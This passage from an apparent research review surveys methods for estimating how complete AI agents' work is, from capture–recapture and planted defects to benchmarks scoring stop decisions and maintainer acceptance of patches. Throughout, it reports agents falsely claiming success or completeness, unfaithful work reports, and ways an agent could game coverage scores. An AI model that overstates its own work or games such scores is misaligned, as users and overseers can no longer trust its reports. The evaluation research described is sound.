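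The estimates worked well for the US states, settling near 50 after about 150 answers, whereas collecting all 50 names took 225 answers on average. For the UN's 192 members, they were accurate on average but varied a lot between runs. For ice cream, they never settled because new flavors kept appearing. Trushkowsky and colleagues quote Good's view that in such cases one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound for that number".

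Some of the errors came from how the workers answered. A few enthusiasts supplied most of the answers and rarely repeated themselves, which produced many items seen only once and made the estimated total too high. Others copied names in order from the same web page, which made the estimate too low. In one UN run, copied lists at times accounted for more than 40 percent of the answers, and after 600 answers the estimate was still about 40 countries too low.

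AI agents could easily cause both errors. An agent that writes one long list names each item once, as an enthusiastic worker does, and several agents that open the same top search result are copying from the same list.

For lists that may have no end, Trushkowsky and colleagues suggest predicting how many new items a given amount of extra work will produce. After workers had given 200 answers naming UN members, the method predicted that another 200 would add 39 countries, and the actual number was 43. It did worse for ice cream flavors. After 1,000 answers, it predicted 35 new flavors from the next 200, but workers supplied 55. After 1,500 answers, it again predicted 35, and workers supplied 39. These predictions help a buyer decide whether more searching is worth the money, though they don't show how complete the list is.

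### Few uses with language models

Only a handful of studies have applied these methods to language models, and several of them estimate what a model might say rather than what exists. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge, such as mathematical theorems, a model has but has not yet expressed.

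Asking one model the same question repeatedly can exhaust what it tends to mention without covering the whole market, which matters if someone uses the model to compile a list. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, asked six models 50 shopping questions, such as which customer-management software is best for a small business, and repeated each question 15 times. The typical question produced 38.5 organizations across all the models, including 15 that only one model named. The best model for a question typically covered only 83 percent of the combined list.

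Żatuchin also found that estimated coverage can reach 100 percent too easily. The estimate was typically 100 percent for Sonar, a model with web search, even though for 32 of the 50 questions at least one organization had appeared in only one of the 15 answers, which is normally a sign that there are more to find. For 12 questions, exactly one organization had appeared once and none had appeared twice, so the formula added 1 × 0 / 2 = 0 unseen organizations. Żatuchin does not treat the estimate as proof that a search is finished.

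*Coverage-Aware Web Crawling* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) came closer to testing an open-world task. Its system used a language model to extract information about makers of semiconductor equipment from 144 web pages. It found 664 items, 587 of them in only one round of searching and 51 in two. Chao1 gave an estimated total of 664 + 587²/(2 × 51) ≈ 4,042, which implies coverage of 16.4 percent. The researchers compared this with a list of 195 known companies, of which the system had found 19, or 9.7 percent.

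The two percentages measure different things, though they look fairly close. The 664 items include products, industry sectors and places as well as companies, and only 19 of the 115 distinct company names matched the reference list. The reported 95 percent interval for the total, 469 to 1,035, also can't be right, because it excludes the estimate of 4,042 and begins below the 664 items already found. The study shows that the formula is easy to add to a web-searching system but provides almost no evidence that the result is accurate.

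A case study in Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that named the right method but didn't use it. Claude Sonnet 5 had to estimate from small paid samples how many distinct high-value documents several sources contained, and its instructions told it to use capture–recapture. The agent sampled about 30 documents from each source, assumed that each source held about 100, and reported a total of 108, when the true total was 1,505.

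A reviewer program that couldn't see the answer flagged that the agent had never measured the size of the sources, so the agent tried again. From one source it drew 450 documents, of which 391 were distinct. It saw 336 of these once and 51 twice. Chao1 gave an estimate of 391 + 336²/(2 × 51) ≈ 1,498, which was the source's actual size. This is a favorable case, because the agent could draw repeated samples from a fixed collection. By contrast, a search engine ranks its results, so the same popular pages keep coming up.

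The agent's new total was 2,471, still 64 percent too high, and its interval of 2,129 to 2,813 did not include the true total. Since the figure for that source's size was right, much of the error probably came from a later step, such as judging which documents were valuable or removing duplicates between sources.

Theodoro mentions two other applications. One estimates how complete a language model's security audits are by treating each angle of the audit as a separate capture. The other uses several models as judges to count mislabeled data, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to improve on a simple count. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these methods reliably estimates how much an agent has missed on the open web.

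### Planting items that the evaluator knows about

An evaluator can avoid a second search by planting items and counting how many the agent finds. Suppose someone adds 20 defects to a program, and an agent finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If the agent found the same 75 percent of the real defects as of the planted ones, the program has about 30/0.75 = 40 real defects, and about 10 are still undiscovered.

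With only 20 planted defects, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. An agent that finds 15 of the 20 could plausibly have a true success rate from 53 to 89 percent. If it also finds 30 real defects, that range implies a total of between 34 and 56 real defects. The larger risk is that the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones. If the agent finds 75 percent of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, there are 60 real defects, and it has missed 30.

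Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications for *GUITAR-Bench*. To make the defects realistic, they distilled 3,595 fixes of real bugs from public software projects into 26 patterns, such as a button that does nothing or a menu hidden behind another element. A language model then introduced these patterns into the applications. To confirm that each defect was visible, the researchers replayed the same steps on a clean copy and a defective one. Human reviewers approved 95 of the 103 defects they checked.

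The agent gets a running application, a general instruction to look for defects, and 300 actions such as clicks and keystrokes. It sees only the screen, and nobody tells it what the application should do or how many defects there are. Claude Code running Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, at 72.6 percent. The same model in a simpler harness had a recall of 42.1 percent, and the weakest model had a recall of 6.3 percent.

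Claude Code displayed the location of 94.7 percent of the defects at some point, but it often failed to trigger them or didn't recognize the result as wrong, so exploring more of the application would not have been enough to find them all. In one example, an agent entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter "works normally".

An agent may also report a defect that matches none of the planted ones. Such a report could be a false alarm or a real bug that was already in the application, so the main results use only recall. An appendix calculates precision as the share of reports that match a planted defect. It is 31.2 percent for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, but Wang and colleagues don't assume that the other reports are wrong. They checked 20 unmatched reports from each of five agents by replaying the agent's steps and reading the source code.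 Eleven of the 20 from Claude Code with Opus 5.5 described genuine defects, compared with only one of the 20 from a DeepSeek model in the simple harness.

If 55 percent of all of Claude Code's unmatched reports were genuine, about 69 percent of its reports would be correct, more than twice the official precision. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and drew equally from real applications and AI-generated imitations of commercial ones. Eight of the ten unmatched reports sampled from the imitations were genuine, compared with three of the ten from real applications.

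The same figures allow a rough estimate of the number of unplanted defects. About 163 of Claude Code's 237 reports matched no planted defect, and on these figures roughly 90 of those would be genuine. Dividing 90 by Claude Code's recall of 72.6 percent gives about 124 unplanted defects. That estimate would be too high if several reports described the same defect, and too low if the unplanted defects were harder to find than the planted ones. They probably were harder to find in the real applications, because the developers had already had a chance to fix the obvious defects.

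GUITAR-Bench also provides a test of capture–recapture, because its total of 95 planted defects is known. Claude Code found 69, and the six models in the simple harness found 53 between them. Together, the seven agents found 77 and missed 18, so the overlap was 69 + 53 − 77 = 45. The formula gives an estimated total of 69 × 53 / 45 ≈ 81. An evaluator without the answer key would therefore have put the agents' combined coverage at 95 percent instead of 81 percent. The agents didn't share an index here, but they found the same defects easy and the same ones hard, which has a similar effect.

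### Pooling many systems' results

Researchers who study search engines have a related problem, since nobody can read every document in a large collection to find the ones that answer a query. They usually solve it by pooling, which means running many systems, collecting the top results from each, and having people judge the combined set, as *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) explains. The relevant documents in this pool become the answer key. Researchers normally count unjudged documents as irrelevant when they score a system.

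This puts later systems at a disadvantage. Suppose a pool contains 50 correct items, and one of the systems that built it found 45 of them. A new system returns 40 items, all correct, but 10 of them aren't in the pool. Its precision appears to be 30/40, or 0.75, but is really 1.00. If someone judges the new items and adds them, the key grows to 60 items. The new system's recall rises from 30/50 to 40/60, and the older system's recall falls from 0.90 to 0.75 even though its results haven't changed.

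The size of this bias depends on the collection. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured it by counting documents that only one family of systems had found as irrelevant. Across six families, this reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on a COVID-19 collection and 8 on a finance collection. It reversed none on a collection of general questions, because the families found much the same documents. Judging the new documents each time a system joined the comparison removed all the ranking errors.

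That remedy requires more judging for every new system, and new judges may not apply the same standard as the old ones. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes training a small classifier for each topic on one person's judgments to keep the standard the same. Other researchers fill the gaps with judgments from a language model. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) warns that if developers also train search systems on such judgments, the model's biases could reinforce themselves.

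Pooling is a good way to compare systems, but it doesn't estimate how many items all of them missed. In the example with 120 and 100 items, the pool holds the 160 items that at least one system found. Capture–recapture estimates that both systems missed another 40.

### Sampling in legal and medical document review

Lawyers and medical researchers often have to show that a search was thorough. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find a required share of the relevant documents in a large collection. In technology-assisted review, people label some documents, software predicts which others are relevant, and people read the most promising ones next. Because the collection is finite, reviewers could read all of it to check whether they had found enough, but they aim to stop much earlier.

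Reviewers can estimate how many relevant documents a collection contains by reading a random sample. Suppose they read 1,000 documents from a collection of 100,000 and find 20 relevant ones, which implies about 2,000 in total. Under the countdown method, they stop once they have found 2,000. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls this method "seriously flawed" because it ignores the uncertainty in the sample. Here the true number could easily be anywhere from 1,300 to 3,100. If it is 3,000, the reviewers stop with a recall of 67 percent. If it is 1,500, they never reach 2,000 and end up reading the whole collection.

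*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes the target method, which guarantees a chosen level of recall with a chosen level of confidence. Reviewers first find some relevant documents by random sampling, then run a separate search until it has found all of them again. If there are ten, a search that had found only 70 percent of all relevant documents would have about a 3 percent chance of including all ten (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03), so finding them all is strong evidence that recall is higher than 70 percent. The ten documents serve the same purpose as planted defects, but they are real and randomly chosen, so they should be typical of the other relevant documents.

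Sampling would also help with the county's bridges. The agent correctly listed eight closures, but the assessor never checked the 290 bridges the agent left out. If the assessor checks 50 of those at random and finds two that closed, the agent probably missed about 290 × 2/50 ≈ 12 closures, which puts its recall near 40 percent. The plausible range is still wide, from about 17 to 71 percent, but before sampling it was 3 to 100 percent. This method requires a list of every bridge to sample from. Nobody has a list of every web page that might mention a competitor, and nobody can draw a random sample of the undiscovered links between proteins and a disease.

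Simpler rules, such as stopping after a long run of irrelevant documents, need no sample but don't show what recall was achieved. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) adapted methods from survey research to estimate recall during a review. They found that the resulting rules accurately met a range of recall targets and substantially reduced the cost.

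Recall may not be the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a recall target gives every relevant study equal weight, whereas in medicine a few large, careful trials often determine the conclusion. It proposes stopping once the evidence is sufficient for the decision the review is meant to inform. A review of a drug could then end with many small studies unread, as long as they were unlikely to change the conclusion about whether the drug works.

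## How can the decision to stop be scored separately from the work?

An evaluator can ask the agent how complete its work is and compare the answer with the truth. Suppose two agents each find 80 of 100 items. One reports that it has found everything, and the other that it has found about 80 percent. Both have a recall of 0.80, so a benchmark that scores only the list gives them the same score, even though only the second agent's user knows there is more to find. On such a benchmark, the agent that found 15.9 percent of an archive and claimed 100 percent would lose points for the missing items but not for the false claim.

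### Reaching a goal and declaring it

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored the decision to stop separately from the work, using VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes. The agent sees the room through a first-person camera, and nothing tells it whether an action worked. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by pointing at a spot in the image, or end the task with a report that gives a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". An agent that uses up its 5 to 40 steps without reporting gets no credit for declaring the result.

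Half of the tasks need one main skill, such as walking up to a visible object or checking whether a microwave is open. The other half combine several, such as finding a hidden object and then switching it on.

VIGIL has two main scores. World completion, or W, is the share of tasks that end with the home in the required state. Benchmark success, or B, is the share in which the agent also reports that state correctly. W minus B is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal but didn't report it correctly.

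Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and examined 10 of them in detail. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, with W at 40.4 and 39.9 percent, but B was 37.1 percent for Doubao and only 17.4 percent for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never stopped to file a report and usually kept moving around the home instead.

| Model | Goal reached (of 1,000 tasks) | Reached and correctly reported | Reached but no report | False claims of success |
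|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL each failed about 600 tasks, but Doubao falsely claimed success 353 times and InternVL only 49 times (last column). A user who mainly wants to avoid being misled might prefer InternVL, despite its much lower B score. B doesn't penalize false claims, and it gives no credit for honestly reporting failure because it only credits agents that reach the goal.

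An agent could therefore do as well as possible on seven of the eight kinds of task by always ending with a claim of success. Chen and colleagues rescored the saved runs as if the models had done this, and B fell for eight of the ten models. But the whole drop comes from the tasks that ask for an object's state, where "success" is never an accepted answer. On the other tasks, the policy makes B equal to W, the highest value B can take.

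Depending on the model, 65 to 88 percent of the false claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, not even by moving closer to the object. The model may have misread the scene, or it may have used the report as a default way to exit, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. B also depends partly on whether the model follows the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on the object-state tasks because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed".

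Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. Gemini then reached the goal more often, and its B rose by 13 points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its B rose by only 1.5 points, and its rate of failing to report stayed about the same. So for some models, getting better at the work doesn't fix the decision to stop.

### From household tasks to open-ended work

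VIGIL's tasks are closed-world because the instruction states the goal. The agent has to recognize that a lamp is on, but it does not have to work out how many lamps there are. A search for every complaint about a product has no visible endpoint, so VIGIL's error rates are weak evidence about that kind of work. The method still applies there, as does the finding that agents with equal results can differ greatly in how they report them.

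Newer models seem to judge their own results better, at least in simulation. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts. It admitted failure in 14, claimed success in three, and hit a limit before making a claim in three. Claude Opus 5, in the researchers' own harness, failed 38 attempts. It admitted failure in 14, claimed success in 13, and made no claim in 11. These numbers are small, and the agents used different harnesses.

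Patient advocacy is closer to open-world work. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from real ones, such as helping a patient get a new walker. The agent starts with a brief and a few contacts, and must learn from insurers, clinics and suppliers what the case requires. It never sees the grader's list of required outcomes.

Across 14 models, 1,053 runs missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of them (71 percent), the agent chose to end the case with required work still open, while only 219 reached the 150-action limit. An agent that ends a case early can still admit in its closing summary that work remains. Of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32 percent were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30 percent. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because the first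 two reviewers often disagreed about what a summary claimed, and about a third of the summaries mixed finished and unfinished work.

When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for the other. The models could do the work once they knew what it consisted of. But a route shows both how to do the work and where it ends, so it's unclear how much each helped.

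*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that customer-service agents wrongly claimed success in 45 percent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the result, the figure was 3 percent. Independent checking may explain the difference, though the telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

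Reading the transcript is a poor way to catch these claims. Advani had five language models judge whether agents had succeeded. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When a missing record means "no"

Before stopping, an agent also has to decide what a missing record means. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this judgment separately in ClosureBench. In one scenario, a rule allows a software service to go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The records show that Service F has passed its tests but don't mention approval. The model must say whether "Service F may go live" is true, false or unknown.

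Each scenario comes in three versions with the same facts and rules. The correct answer is "unknown" if the records may be incomplete and "false" if they are complete. In the third version, the records are complete only for certain kinds of fact, so the answer is "false" if those include permission to go live and "unknown" otherwise.

Each of the 320 scenarios has three versions, for a total of 960 questions. In 128 control scenarios, the records determine the answer in every version. In the other 192, the right answer depends on the statement about completeness. A model that always treats missing facts as unknown would get 70 percent of the questions right, so Belardinelli and colleagues also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model got right in all three versions.

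The last two columns of the table cover only the third version. They show separately how often a model was right when the missing fact belonged to the complete part of the records and when it belonged to the open part.

| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Complete part | Open part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
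| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

The most common error was answering "unknown" even though the prompt had declared the relevant records complete. Models made this error more often than the opposite one, treating missing information as proof of absence. When they had to choose an action, five of the six models asked for more information in 21 to 46 percent of the cases where they should have refused the request. An agent that makes this mistake keeps searching after it has enough information to decide.

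Some models treated missing information as proof. In a version with one complete source and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash made this error in about 30 percent of the cases where the question should have stayed open. Mistral Small made it in 8 percent, Llama 4 Scout in 3 percent, and the other three models never did.

These rates probably don't apply to web searches. ClosureBench specifies which records are complete and how to interpret a gap, whereas an agent that has run ten searches that found nothing has to decide whether they were enough. The questions also come from templates, involve no tools, and haven't been tried on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

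### Scoring claimed coverage

In open-ended work, an agent needs to estimate how much it has found, not just claim success or failure. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. They showed each model some of a document's passages and asked what share of the document these made up. Every model saw the same partial sets, so skill at searching couldn't affect the result.

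Always guessing the average share would have beaten four of the six models. Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported near-complete coverage when it had seen very little, while GPT-4o-mini rarely reported it even when it had seen almost everything. All six are small or fairly old, so current models may do better.

Kim and colleagues then used articles with known answers to calculate a margin that would cover a model's error 90 percent of the time. An agent could stop once its estimate minus the margin reached the user's target. The best model's margin on Wikipedia was 38 percentage points, so even an estimate of 100 percent would support a claim of only 62 percent, and an agent with a target of 80 percent could never stop. The 90 percent guarantee applies to a single estimate on articles similar to those used to calculate the margin. An agent that checks repeatedly and stops at the first high estimate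 is more likely to stop on an overestimate.

An evaluator with an answer key could score an agent on three things: recall, the error in its claimed coverage, and whether it falsely claimed to be finished. The claim error is claimed coverage minus actual coverage, so a positive number means that the agent claimed too much. For a list of 100 items:

| Items found | Agent's claim | Recall | Claim error | False claim of completion |
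|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | "Complete" | 0.80 | +0.20 | Yes |
| 80 | "About 80 percent" | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| 80 | "About 99 percent" | 0.80 | +0.19 | No |
| 1 | "About 1 percent" | 0.01 | 0 | No |

The last row shows that the easiest way to game the claim error is to do almost nothing and report that accurately. Reporting recall as well exposes this. An agent could also learn that it usually finds about 80 percent on a particular benchmark and claim 80 percent every time. To guard against that, the evaluator can vary the difficulty of the tasks and check whether the agent's claims are more accurate than a constant guess. When averaging over many tasks, the evaluator should use absolute errors, or claims that are 20 points too high will cancel out claims that are 20 points too low.

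The penalty for falsely claiming completion should be large enough to deter an agent from claiming it when unsure. If a correct claim earns one point and a false one loses *P* points, claiming completion raises the agent's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *P*/(1 + *P*). With a penalty of four points, the agent should be more than 80 percent sure. With no penalty, as in VIGIL's B score, it should always claim success.

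An agent can avoid this penalty by never claiming to be finished, by claiming 99 percent, or by not mentioning completeness at all. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 5. But Grok did not mention the gap in another 66 percent, while Opus 5 always either explicitly claimed completeness or admitted the gap. If silence counts as misleading, Grok rises to 76 percent and Opus 5 stays at 59 percent, which reverses their order. The simplest approach is to require a number from every agent and treat a missing one as a claim of 100 percent.

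An admission of incomplete work is usually believable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. All nine reports that they did contradict had claimed completion.

Runs that report honestly can still do worse work. Among Smyth and colleagues' runs, those that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8 percent of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete one missed 58.2 percent. A single score combining review quality and honesty could hide which runs reviewed better or which reported more honestly.

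An agent can also make a false claim about real work that it didn't fully check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a program's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious security findings. The change had no effect on the program's search page, which still requested 100 results at a time. Overstated completeness was the most common type of false claim in the study, with 110 cases.

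All of these scores depend on the answer key. Suppose 100 items exist, but the key lists only the 80 that the agent found. A correct claim to have found 80 percent then appears 20 points too low, and a false claim to have found everything gets a perfect score. If the key may have gaps, the evaluator should compare the claim with a range of plausible totals.

### When stopping is right although items remain

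An agent doesn't have to find everything to make a good decision to stop. If *p* is the chance that the next observation yields a new item, *v* is the item's value and *c* is the cost of the observation, another observation is worthwhile when:

*p* × *v* > *c*

Suppose a new item is worth $2 and an observation costs 5 cents. The agent breaks even when the chance of finding a new item is 2.5 percent. It should continue if the chance is 5 percent, since the expected gain is 10 cents, and stop if the chance is 2 percent, since the expected gain is only 4 cents.

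Many items may remain at that point. If 20 are left and each has a 0.1 percent chance of turning up in the next observation, the chance of finding any of them is about 2 percent. Finding one more would take about 50 observations and cost $2.50, more than the item is worth. Once only one is left, finding it would take about 1,000 observations and cost $50. The agent is right to stop at 80 of 100 items, but it would be wrong to call the list complete.

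The Good–Turing formula can estimate the chance of finding something new, but after only a few hundred observations the estimate is often too rough to distinguish 5 percent from 2 percent.

The rule also looks only one observation ahead, which can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose opening a new database costs $1 and has a 10 percent chance of revealing 50 new items worth $2 each. The expected gain is $10, but an agent that considers only the next search result would not open it.

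With an answer key, an evaluator can score the decision to stop by making the agent continue and checking what it finds. Suppose another 500 observations would have cost $25. Stopping saved $15 if they would have turned up five items worth $10 in total, but lost $15 if they would have turned up 20 items worth $40. Luck affects any single run, so the evaluator would need to average over many runs.

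Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. In the hardest online shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), the best product was far into 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable but inferior product. Whether stopping there was a mistake depends on how much better the best product was, but loading another page takes an agent very little effort.

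The models tested in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), most of them small, kept querying a source after judging its results useless. Telling them their budget made them stop near the deadline rather than when the evidence ran out.

Another way to separate the stop decision from the work is to let a separate program make it. *HESP* (2026) tested this with agents that investigate alerts, using a simple program that could choose the next check, end the investigation, or both. Llama 3.1 8B never finished a case on its own. When the program could end the investigation and the model still chose the checks, 86 percent of cases reached a verified conclusion. None did when the program chose the checks but the model had to decide when to stop.

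For another model in the same experiment, the choice of checks mattered more. It completed 8 percent of cases alone, 93 percent when the program only chose the checks, and 69 percent when the program could also end the investigation. A single success rate would have shown that both models did badly, but not that one mainly needed help deciding when to stop and the other mainly needed help choosing checks.

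## What if the unknown part is the standard of acceptable work?

An agent asked to fix a single bug knows how much there is to do, but it may not know what reviewers will accept. Passing the tests is a poor guide to what they will accept, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed. On freelance projects that experts judge against a professional's work, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. These results rarely show whether an agent failed to discover the standard or understood it but couldn't meet it.

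### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch, or proposed code change, by running tests, but in a real project a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, compares the two standards.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 reported issues, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

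The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human fixes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower before it.

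The 68 percent figure means that even the maintainers who apply the standard don't apply it consistently. On average, they judged the human fixes to be about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small details. METR also tried a more lenient rule, which accepted any patch that the maintainers rated at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. Under that rule, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

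Only some of the rejections came from an unstated standard. The maintainers chose among three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the last is clearly about quality beyond what the issue asked for. If a patch doesn't fix the bug, the agent has failed the stated task and the tests have missed it. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 had more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

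METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

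The choice of standard also affects estimates of how long a task agents can handle. According to the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the task length at which models succeed half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success means a maintainer's approval. It's less clear whether the gap between scores under the two standards is growing. Scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work, but the difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

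### Which requirements the tests left out

A smaller study from the year before, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail about the missing requirements. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

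| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Still, the passing patches had nearly as many problems with tests, documentation and formatting as the failing ones. METR estimated that each passing patch would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

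One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji into its component characters. The 26 test cases check what the function returns, for example that the first three characters of "hello" are "hel". They don't check whether the agent documented the code or wrote its own tests. Tests like these, which OpenAI has criticized as too strict, can therefore also be too lenient.

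In this study, the agent could have discovered most of the standard. METR's researchers read every issue and concluded that none required private knowledge, and the projects were well organized and thoroughly documented. A new contributor could have opened a neighboring function and seen what its documentation and tests looked like. The agent made partial progress on these requirements, so it had probably noticed some of them. METR's counts don't separate the requirements it overlooked from those it tried and failed to meet.

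### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a rubric

One response is to write the missing requirements down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed criteria for a mergeable patch and marked some as "blockers". A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and how much each one counts.

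Programs check some of these criteria directly. For example, they run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. If the tests pass there, they can't be testing the fix. Other checks limit how much of the project the patch may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another model can adapt the evaluation's tests to the function names the agent chose, so that they don't reject a good patch over a name.

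The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest. In one task, it must create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that sends warnings to a program's error output, and use it for every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the warning will be split, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

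It's debatable whether that requirement was hidden. The instruction to use the function for every warning arguably covers all the lines, but an agent could reasonably think it had complied. The agent didn't know that the maintainer wanted the function so they could change all the warnings in one place.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. These scores are probably out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version of the benchmark that also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

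With a rubric like this, the agent still has to discover what is required, but the grader checks a fixed set of criteria. If a maintainer forgets to write down something they care about, agents aren't penalized for ignoring it. Lu and colleagues try to catch such gaps by having each task's author attempt to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a good solution that differs from the official one, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it.

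### Work that a client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because an agent's work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They instead asked evaluators to compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

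The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for pay. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and any files that came with it, but not the professional's result. Three evaluators judge each submission by majority vote.

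The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they shared a standard, because almost all of the agents' work failed. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of submissions at random would agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). A separate exercise, in which evaluators compared two agents' work, provides better evidence. They agreed 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and rarely preferred opposite agents.

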